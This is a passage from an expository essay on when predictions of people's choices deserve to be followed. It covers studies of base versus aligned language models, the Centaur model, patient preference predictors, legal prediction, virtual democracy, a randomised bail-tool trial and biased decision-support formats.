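If the second stage pulls a model away from what people do, an aligned model should predict people's choices less well than its base model. Shapira and colleagues tested this with 120 pairs, each made up of a base model and an aligned model from the same developer. They used 10,050 decisions by people in games that lasted several rounds:

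| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base model predicts better | Aligned model predicts better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a split of a sum that loses value each round | 1,788 | 75 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Persuasion | Whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, refuse it or deal with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
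| Two simple games, ten rounds each | Which of two options to choose | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

One of the simple games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In the other game, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the game so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice. They correlated these probabilities with what the players did, and in each pair of models, the one with the higher correlation won. They excluded a pair from a game if either model assigned too little probability to the permitted choices, or if both predicted badly. That left 235 comparisons, about half of those possible, and base models won 213 of them. Base models also won clearly at every other exclusion cut-off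 the researchers tried.

Base models won about five to one when both models got plain text, and again when both got the chat format that only the aligned model had trained on, so the prompt format doesn't explain the result. Asking the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the aligned ones, which lost 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation with that wording.

Aligned models did better where players had no history together:

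| Setting | Base model predicts better | Aligned model predicts better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Simple games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

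In the games played once, which came from a set of 2,416 with about 93,000 human decisions, aligned models led by 4.1 to 1 overall and were ahead in all 12 types of game. They also led by 2.2 to 1 on the 1,001 lottery problems, which involved no opponent.

Many of the pairs are different sizes of the same model, so these counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The Qwen family made up 97 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games. But base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, so the result doesn't depend on Qwen.

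### Approved behaviour or textbook behaviour?

Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment moves a model's predictions towards behaviour that people endorse. Raters like cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, but players retaliate when cheated and bluff to get a better deal. In a single round, players have nothing to retaliate for, so their behaviour is closer to what people approve of. They also argue that alignment can't simply have damaged the models, since damaged models would have done worse everywhere.

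Their most direct evidence concerns *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. In the games played once, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the equilibrium. The average correlation was 0.41 for the aligned models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models', so alignment had moved predictions towards the equilibrium.

But the equilibrium move can be the opposite of the one raters would approve of. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which a rater would not call cooperative. This evidence therefore better supports a move towards the textbook answer than a move towards what raters endorse. Shapira and colleagues note that such games are common in the text that models learn from, and that alignment may reinforce textbook responses. Alignment might also damage an ability such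 as keeping track of a long exchange, which would make predictions worse only in later rounds. The researchers accept that they can't rule out every other explanation.

### Does a worse predictor give better advice?

The researchers suggest that an aligned model might predict people's choices poorly because it is better at identifying what they should do. Their experiments can't establish that, because they compared the models' outputs with people's choices and never had anyone follow a model's advice. When a model predicts a choice wrongly, the option it picked may be better or worse than the one the person chose.

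Good advice often depends on predicting other people. Suppose a woman is in the last round of a bargaining game over $100, and both players get nothing if the other player refuses her offer:

| Her offer | She keeps | True chance that he accepts | Her average gain | Gain if he were 95% likely to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $80 | 40% | $32 | $76 |
| $40 | $60 | 90% | $54 | $57 |

A model that assumes people care only about money will predict that the man accepts almost any offer, since $20 is better than nothing. It will advise the woman to offer him $20, and she will earn $22 less on average than she could have. If she wants to make more money, she needs a model that accurately predicts he would rather get nothing than accept an insulting offer.

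*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports errors of this kind. Chatbots' predictions of people's choices between gambles followed the average payoff more closely than the actual choices do. This is compatible with the aligned models' lead on lotteries, because a model can predict better than its base model and still make people look too rational. When the chatbots inferred what someone wanted from what he had chosen, their guesses closely matched people's guesses. People also tend to overestimate how rational others are, so the models may have learned what people believe about each other.

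When advice depends less on predicting others, departing from typical behaviour could improve it. But Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found departures that are hard to defend by any standard. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* compared chatbots' advice on moral dilemmas with people's answers. The chatbots were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, as the raters' approval would suggest. They also favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, and most leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded.

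Suppose a man asks such a chatbot whether he should move his father into a care home, and it says no. It might also have said no if he had asked whether he should keep his father at home. At least one of those answers is bad advice, whatever the right decision is. The team compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and found that this training was the likely source of both biases. The training had made the models less like people, but it had not made them better advisers.

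A chatbot can also mix prediction and recommendation in a single number. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* that when a model picks a value for something, the value reflects what is typical but is shifted towards what is ideal. They found this shift in subjects such as public health and economics. Suppose patients typically need ten weeks to recover from an operation, six weeks would be ideal, and a chatbot gives eight. A patient who reads that as a forecast will book too little sick leave, and one who reads it as a goal will aim for a slower recovery than the ideal.

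### Do newer models behave differently?

Those last three studies mostly tested models from 2024 or earlier, which developers have since replaced. For the gap between base and aligned models, there is newer evidence. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared models on about 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Aligned models predicted the responses less well than their base models in almost every comparison, and the gap has grown from one generation of the Qwen models to the next:

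| Generation | Average gap between base and aligned models |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The gap is measured in standard deviations, and even the largest is small. Base models kept getting better at predicting people over the same period. The gap was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's habitual errors in reasoning, and that training for correct answers then overwrites those errors. If so, a growing gap could mean better advice on problems with a right answer. It could equally come from stronger flattery, and the scores don't show which.

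Binz and colleagues found the gap in every kind of experiment, but Shapira and colleagues found that it reversed in games played only once. This disagreement may come from the data. Each transcript in Binz and colleagues' larger study covers a whole session, including the participant's earlier answers, so most of the study's predictions resemble those for the later rounds of a game. The two teams also scored the models differently. Neither team could test the leading commercial chatbots this way, because the chatbots' developers don't release the base models.

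Many people tell a chatbot about themselves, hoping for more personal advice. Binz and colleagues gave the models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and other details when available. This barely changed how well the models predicted that person's responses.

### Centaur, a model trained to choose like people

Developers can also train the second stage on what people do instead of what they approve of. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this with a model called Centaur. They turned 160 psychology experiments into text, including gambles, memory tests and slot-machine games, in which 60,092 participants made more than 10 million choices. They kept the 70 billion adjustable numbers in Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, fixed and trained a small set of added ones. The training rewarded Centaur only for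 predicting participants' responses, such as which key a person pressed, and not for predicting the rest of the text.

The team kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Its score was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a model gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Converting the averages back into probabilities makes them easier to read:

| | Score | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
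|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models, each built for one kind of experiment | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than Llama when the researchers changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option game, or used logic problems, which they had left out of the training data. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (2024), also reports good results on moral decisions and economic games.

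Critics suspected that Centaur ignored the tasks and relied on patterns in people's key presses, such as a habit of repeating the last choice. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested it on four experiments after deleting the instructions, and again after replacing them with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they deleted everything except the key presses, Centaur beat the specialised models on two. Liu and Ding acknowledge that Centaur did better with the original text.

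The test with the letter J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. The rest of the text still showed a participant pressing other keys, so a good predictor of that participant should have ignored the order. Obeying it would have made the model a better assistant but a worse predictor. Ding told Live Science, for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the aim was to check whether Centaur performs well "for the right reasons", not to deny its value.

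Oh and Gobet (2026) answered much of the criticism with a broader test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data. With eight of the models, they then removed information step by step in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When they also replaced what participants had seen and been told with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing, so key presses alone were not enough to predict people's choices. But the models were much weaker on unfamiliar experiments, where only three of the fourteen beat the best model without the extra training. Centaur did better in the 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, where its training improved predictions on tasks it hadn't seen.

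Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than simulating her behaviour through a whole task, because the model is given her earlier choices, which reveal a lot about her. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play a slot-machine game on its own, its average score of 54 was close to people's 53. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that in that game and another, Centaur predicted choices well but simulated behaviour poorly. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur kept following outdated rules more often than people do. A news story in *Science* (O'Grady, 2025) reports complaints that it could recall too many digits and respond faster than any human.

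Other critics accept the predictions but deny that they explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur includes no mechanism by which people choose. Oh and Gobet largely agree, and recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists can see how much their theories leave out. The missing mechanism would also matter to someone seeking advice, because if Centaur gives one option a 70% probability, she can't tell whether people choose it for a good reason, out of habit or by mistake.

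In one of the paper's sample problems, a participant can take a lottery with an 80% chance of paying 4 points, or 3 points for certain, and he takes the 3 points. The lottery is worth 3.2 points on average, so over 100 such choices he would give up about 20 points. If most participants choose as he did, Centaur should correctly predict that they will take the certain option. Someone who only wants points should take the lottery instead, though someone who would hate to end up with nothing may be right to take the 3 points.

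In another of the experiments, participants see a series of letters and press a key to say whether each matches the one two places earlier. People sometimes forget the earlier letter, so a perfect version of Centaur would give some probability to the wrong key, and would give it most of the probability on letters that most people get wrong. A program that stored the last two letters would help someone taking the test more than Centaur would.

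## When does a predicted choice deserve to be followed?

In that letter test, the right key doesn't depend on which key people press. In other decisions, the right choice is the one a particular person would make, so an accurate prediction of her choice seems to be all the advice anyone needs.

Whether a person's predicted choice deserves to be followed depends on why her choice matters. Her choice may be *evidence* of what is good for her, since she knows her own life better than most other people do. It may also have *authority*, meaning that others should go along with it because she has the right to make it. A waiter who has served a customer for years may be 95% sure that she'll order the soup, so he can sensibly start heating some. He still has to ask her, and if she orders the fish, he has to bring her the fish, even though soup was more likely.

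### Patients who can't choose

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Her rescuers revived her, but lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had left no *advance directive*, a document recording the treatments a person would want if they could no longer decide. Her husband and parents disagreed strongly about what she would have wanted.

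The usual standard for such cases in many countries is *substituted judgement*. The patient's surrogate, the person who decides for her and usually a relative, should choose what she would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the normative claim that following that decision is the ethical choice. The normative claim is a bridging premise, like the one the bail example needed. Some people reject it because they think the family's well-being should count too, but those who accept it have only the factual question left to answer.

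Relatives often wrongly predict which treatments a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in various imaginary situations, and the surrogates separately guessed their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those the law would have assigned, and doctors did worse in several studies. Discussing treatment in advance didn't help overall, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had done so were considerably more accurate.

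Shalowitz and colleagues then tried one crude rule for everybody. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she doesn't want it otherwise. They based the rule on opinion polls, including one in which 75% of 1,311 American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. In the scenarios where the team could compare the two methods, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than the others, but the rule still did as well as the people closest to the patient while using only her prognosis.

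Part of the trouble is that patients' own answers are unsteady. *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons* (Kim, 2014) puts the reliability of people's preferences about future treatment at 60–80% and argues that this limits how well anyone can validate a predictor. Suppose a woman has a settled wish, and each answer she gives has an 85% chance of matching it. If her errors are independent, two answers given months apart will agree about 75% of the time. A model that always predicted her settled wish would match only 85% of her answers. A relative who matched 68% of her answers would be right about the wish about 76% of the time. By this measure, Earp and colleagues seem harsh in calling surrogates only slightly better than chance.

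### Predicting the patient's wishes

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, propose a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would refine the crude rule. They would ask a representative sample of adults 110 to 130 questions, mostly about their background, health, values and experience of hospitals. The rest would cover their general goals for care and how much they would want various treatments, given each treatment's burdens, its expected outcome, and that outcome's likelihood and duration. The model would then estimate a new patient's wishes from those of similar people. Doctors and surrogates would consult it when they know neither what the patient would want nor which treatment is medically best.

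The survey is meant to record considered preferences, and it can do this better than a file of past decisions because its designers can explain the options before people choose. But its respondents are healthy enough to answer questions, so they may be poor judges of life with a severe brain injury.

The model would also be wrong about anyone who differs from others of her age and background. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a *personalised* predictor, a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. It might predict that S would want to continue tube feeding even if most women like her wouldn't. They also want it to predict how she would want others to make the decision, and how sure she was of her wishes.

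Nobody had built such a system when it was proposed, but researchers have since tested two simpler versions. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographics, one on information that hospitals usually have, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. The comparison with partners is more informative than the 70.6% figure, because a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 70% if 70% of participants had wanted resuscitation.

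Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 of each patient's treatment choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 more with 70.5% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 64% with ten sample choices and to 53%, barely better than a coin toss, with five. A real patient's emails are unlikely to contain 28 clearly described choices between treatments.

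Both tests measure agreement with people's answers about imaginary situations. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues to their critics, accepts that nobody can check a prediction against what an incapacitated patient really wanted. If she dies, nobody can ask her, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. The paper points out that relatives' guesses have the same problem.

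An accurate probability wouldn't end the disagreement in S's family either. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that she would refuse tube feeding. If keeping her alive against her wishes is as bad as letting her die against them, the doctors should stop feeding her. If wrongly letting her die is three times as bad, they should continue, because stopping would require a chance above 75%. Under substituted judgement, the doctors should also use S's own weighting of the two errors, but she left no record of it.

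### Does a statistical guess respect the patient?

Some critics would object even to a very accurate model. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) compares such a model to a well-known legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city, and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. If the witness is right 80% of the time, there is still a 96% chance that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, far above the "more likely than not" standard for civil cases. Yet most American courts wouldn't hold the company liable on those numbers alone and would want evidence about this particular bus.

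Sharadin then describes a hospital policy that he stresses nobody recommends. A patient refuses extensive palliative care in her advance directive. The hospital gives it to her anyway, because 99.94% of people like her want it and people are sometimes mistaken about their own preferences. If the model is more reliable than her own introspection, she can't complain that the hospital made her less likely to get what she wants. Sharadin still suspects she has a real complaint. He concludes only that anyone who is troubled by relying on bare statistics in court should also be troubled by relying on them in hospitals.

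Her complaint makes more sense as one about authority than as one about evidence. By signing the directive, she made a decision that was hers to make, yet the hospital treated it as evidence that other evidence could outweigh. Patients who can speak may refuse treatment even when their doctors are sure they will regret it. But S signed nothing, so a prediction about her wouldn't override any decision of hers. The complaint is therefore weakest in cases like S's, for which Rid and Wendler designed their predictor.

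Starke and Jox (2024) raise a different objection in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*. They think that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding and applying her own reasoning, which takes real acquaintance with her life, whereas a prediction can be right by pure chance. They also worry that a language model could use the patient's favourite phrases while giving the most common opinion in its training data, or that its answer could change when someone rewords the question, which would make it unreliable.

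Earp and colleagues reply that critics hold the model to a higher standard than they apply to relatives. Suppose a husband correctly reports what his wife recently told him she would want, but doesn't know why she would want it. Few people would say that following his report fails to respect her. Many patients can't explain their own preferences either.

This reply works well for a model trained on S's own statements, because its prediction, like her husband's report, is based on what she said. It works less well for a prediction based on her age and education, which would change if other young women had answered the survey differently, even if S were exactly the same. But her husband and her parents can't all be right, so some of her relatives are guessing too. If a relative guesses from what young women generally want, that guess is no more respectful of S than the model's prediction.

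Starke and Jox later helped to build the Swiss model, which Earp and colleagues find ironic. But helping to build such a model is compatible with opposing reliance on it. In 2024, Starke and Jox had called for someone to test whether such models work, and their objection would apply even if a model were perfectly accurate.

Patients may also care who decides. According to Earp and colleagues, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what they want. For these patients, following a more accurate model could lead to the treatment they would choose, but by a process they would reject. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine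 how the decision is made. This is hard to reconcile with substituted judgement, under which the surrogate's role is to carry out the patient's wishes.

A person can settle much of this while she is still able to. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues describe other researchers' suggestion that the program draft an advance directive for her to correct and approve. Once she approves the draft, it records her decision rather than a prediction of her wishes.

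### Can a judge follow a forecast of her own ruling?

In *The Path of the Law*, an 1897 speech at Boston University, the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes said that by the law he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". He asked his audience to consider a bad man who cares nothing for morality but wants to stay out of jail and avoid paying damages. Such a man wants to know what a court will decide, whether or not its decision follows from sound principles.

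Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, warns that later generations read their own theories into Holmes's speech, and that Holmes's fondness for radical phrases led him to overstate his conclusions. But the speech is hard to fault as an account of what clients want from a lawyer. Suppose a tenant sues her landlord for $10,000, and going to trial will cost her $2,000 whether she wins or loses. If a model predicts a 70% chance that she will win, a trial is worth $5,000 to her on average. If she cares only about the money, she should accept any settlement above that, and she doesn't need to know whether the court would be right to rule for her.

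The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that predictive theories of law like Holmes's leave out how judges use rules. A judge who punishes someone uses the rule as her guide and the fact that he broke it as her justification. John Finnis, another legal philosopher, quotes Hart's remark that a judge's statement that a rule is valid "constitutes not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision". Similarly, a baseball umpire has to call strikes based on where the ball went, even though a fan can bet on what the call will be.

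Suppose the judge in the tenant's case does consult the model. It gives a 70% chance that she will rule for the tenant, so she does. If it had favoured the landlord and she had followed it, her ruling would have matched the forecast too. Her agreement with the forecast therefore can't show that she ruled correctly. Lawyers also often say that a country's highest court got the law wrong, which would be hard to explain if the law were only whatever courts do.

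A forecast can also be accurate for reasons that no judge could give for a ruling. A model might learn that one judge sides with landlords in 80% of cases. A tenant's lawyer would want to know this before the trial, but the judge couldn't cite it in her opinion as a reason to rule for the landlord.

A judge gets better guidance from a prediction of how other judges would rule than from a prediction of her own ruling. If nine out of ten experienced colleagues would rule for the tenant in an eviction case, a judge who leans the other way has grounds to recheck her reasoning, because their agreement is evidence that she has missed something. Another court's likely ruling can also matter because of that court's authority. American federal courts occasionally have to apply state law to a question that the state's highest court has never answered. When they do, they try to predict how that court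 would rule, because it has the final say on the state's law. They usually work from its past decisions and the reasons it gave, which they can set out in an opinion and the losing party can challenge on appeal.

Past decisions have a kind of authority that predictions lack. A precedent binds later courts because a court heard the arguments, decided the case and took responsibility for the result, and no court has done this for a predicted ruling.

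### Votes that nobody cast

Many decisions belong to a group rather than to one patient or judge. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes *virtual democracy*, a proposal to automate such decisions. A system models each person's preferences, predicts what each would choose in a new case, and applies a voting rule to the predictions. Virtual democracy appeals most where cases are too frequent or urgent for a real vote.

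*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) is about kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm chooses among the possible swaps, and the algorithm's designers have to decide which patients come first when not everyone can get a kidney.

The method of combining the predictions can change who that is. Suppose the models of three voters score two patients as follows:

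| | Patient A | Patient B | Predicted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 5 | 6 | B |
| Voter 2 | 5 | 6 | B |
| Voter 3 | 9 | 3 | A |
| Average of the three models | 6.3 | 5 | A |

Patient B wins the predicted vote by two to one. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2017) uses a common shortcut, averaging the voters' models into one and treating the averaged model's output as the group's choice. In this example, the averaged model picks patient A instead, because the third voter's strong preference outweighs the other two voters' weak ones. People disagree about whether strong preferences should count for more or each person should get one equal vote, and making the three models more accurate would not settle that disagreement.

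Another problem with majority voting is that when the same people decide many cases, a group of 60% who always agree will win every time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* studies rules that let a united 40% decide a fair share of the cases. The researchers tested their rules on data from the Moral Machine, a website where people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The voters in these tests were models of whole countries, and there were 100 rounds with 100 options each.

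Earlier work found that grouping respondents by country made predictions more accurate. But a country's model may match the views of only a few of its citizens, and a minority there loses its separate vote. The researchers say their results don't show that such models are fit for real use.

Even with one model per person, a virtual election can pick the right winner while mispredicting many individual votes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people favour option A, and the models predict each person's vote correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. Option A will then get about 540 predicted votes, and will win more than 99% of the time. The count is strong evidence of what the majority wants, but the program will have recorded about 300 people as voting for the option they oppose.

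If those people had a right to vote, they could object even though the result was correct. Officials can't cancel an election even when the polls leave no doubt about who will win. Unlike a model of last year's opinions, an election lets people listen to the campaign, change their minds or hand in a blank ballot, and it gives the losers the same chance as everyone else to affect the result.

Defenders of virtual democracy can answer that a kidney exchange would never hold a vote on each match anyway. Realistically, a small committee would set the priorities, and it could use predicted votes to learn what a much larger group of people think is fair. That is a good use of predicted votes, but it treats them as evidence. Members of the public who compare imaginary patients in a survey have no personal right to decide who gets a kidney, so predicting their choices doesn't create an obligation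 to follow them. As with the judgements that Delphi learned from, the weight these choices deserve depends on how reliable the people who made them are.

Voters could give a virtual vote some authority by holding a real vote to adopt the system, much as a patient gives a draft directive authority by approving it. They might agree to let a program vote for them on routine matters unless they step in. The program's votes would then count because people had agreed to let them, but that agreement would mean little for someone who was never told she could step in.

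## What happens when a decision maker is shown a prediction?

A virtual vote would replace the people who decide. Courts and hospitals more often use *decision support*, software that gives its output to a person who makes the final decision. That person can supply the standard that a prediction lacks. But the software's designers may already have applied their own standard, and the output can change that person's decision for reasons other than the information it contains.

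### Where values enter a bail tool

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the American pretrial tool mentioned earlier, works in two steps. First, it combines nine factors, such as age and earlier convictions, into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violence. It does not use race or gender. Then a Decision Making Framework (DMF) turns the scores into recommended release conditions. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, explain that this second step adds the community's policies and values, state law and local resources.

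Two counties can therefore give the same man the same scores but make different recommendations. One might recommend releasing him on a promise to return. The other might recommend $500 bail because it tolerates fewer missed court dates, or because it has no staff to supervise him.

The first step also involves choices, starting with what to predict. Researchers who study the tool refer to "new criminal activity", but the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* makes clear that the score predicts new arrests.

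### A trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, agreed to test the tool in a randomised trial. Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner acting as judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) or to set cash bail. People who can't pay the bail stay in jail.

In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and court staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The commissioner got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. The trial tested the prediction and the recommendation together, so it can't show which of them had an effect.

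The first analysis covered 1,891 people. Commissioners gave signature bonds to 74.8% of them without the printout and 74.4% with it. Two nearly identical totals can hide changes in opposite directions, though. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the tool's recommendation, including the recommendations that nobody had shown to the commissioner. These are the shares of cases in which the decision matched:

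| Recommendation | Commissioner hadn't seen it | Commissioner had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |

The printout made commissioners slightly more lenient in some cases and slightly harsher in others, but they still rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail. The tool may matter most when a commissioner is undecided. PBS Wisconsin reports a hearing in which a prosecutor wanted $300 bail and the defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner described it as a "close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation for the bond.

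The final results, which Griffin and colleagues published in January 2024, confirm a modest shift towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, the share with signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when the commissioner had the printout. But the trial found no significant change in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. For example, 28% of people in the printout group were linked to new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group.

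Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. One is that people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail rarely changed what people did. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a small cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect prediction couldn't have helped the commissioners much.

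The New York bail study estimated large gains for a court that released people in the order its model ranked them, but commissioners in Dane County could overrule their tool and often did. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research on such tools and also concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Were the recommendations too harsh?

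Commissioners who ignored the tool may have been right to do so. Imai and colleagues estimated that 67% of the people in their data would have come to court whatever the commissioner decided, and that more than 90% would not have committed a violent crime. For the vast majority, a signature bond was the better decision unless one considers misconduct much worse than needless harshness. This was true even of people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, so the recommendations may have been harsher than necessary.

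That estimate assumes the researchers' data contained everything relevant that the commissioners knew. But commissioners also read a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. Imai and colleagues checked how sensitive their main results were to such gaps, but researchers can also use the trial itself to avoid the assumption.

When a commissioner sets cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. But cases got a printout at random, so the groups with and without one should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well on a bond. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 700 of whom would behave well. If the commissioner gives bonds to 550 of those 700 without the printout and to 560 with it, she has set needless bail for 150 people in the first group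 and 140 in the second. Researchers can count the 550 and the 560 because those people got bonds and behaved well. They don't know the 700, but the difference in needless bail is 10 whatever that number is.

With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the commissioners' accuracy when they had the printout. They also estimated that if the court had followed every recommendation, it would have set needless bail more often, particularly for non-white people. Whether that makes the tool worse than the commissioners depends on how bad needless bail is compared with the outcome it is meant to prevent. The commissioners' own decisions were better if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. Below those ratios, the data don't show which is better.

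The team also gave the facts behind the scores to the language model Llama 3 and asked it to choose between release and bail. It too was harsher than the commissioners.

Both papers used interim data, and one reports that 29% of the same 1,891 people missed court while the other reports 18%. Their exact ratios therefore deserve less confidence than the final report's finding of no effect.

### An instruction or a flag

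The printout in Dane County combined a prediction with a recommendation. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 other people online and gave each person eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and the researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

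The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random. Some participants decided alone, while others saw the output of a language model. One version of the model was equally likely to suggest calling the police for every group, while another was trained to suggest it more often for Black and Muslim men. Some of the participants who saw the output received it as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag for risk of violence in exactly the cases where the instruction would have been to call the police.

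The results for the biased model are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that race or religion made no difference. A ratio of 1.54 means that if participants called the police on, say, 30% of white men, they would call the police on about 40% of Black men in the same situation.

| | No software | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black rather than white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
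| Clinicians, Muslim rather than no religion mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Others, Black rather than white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others, Muslim rather than no religion mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for the biased instruction are statistically distinguishable from 1. Clinical training gave no clear protection.

These figures alone don't establish that flags are safer, because the margins of error for the two formats overlap in some rows. The evidence is stronger on how far people followed the model. This table shows how much an instruction or flag raised the odds that a participant would call the police:

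| | Instruction | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Others, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Others, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |

Participants followed the biased instructions but ignored the biased flags, even though the two contained almost the same information. Participants had been told to call the police if they thought someone might be violent. The flag left them to take the last step, from "he may be violent" to "call the police", and that seems to have been enough to make them think about the case themselves.

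However, people without clinical training didn't detectably respond to the unbiased model's flags either, so the flag format may protect people from bad output partly by leading them to ignore good output too. Clinicians did respond to the unbiased model's flags. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased model's flags because it flagged so many calls, but the experiment didn't test this.

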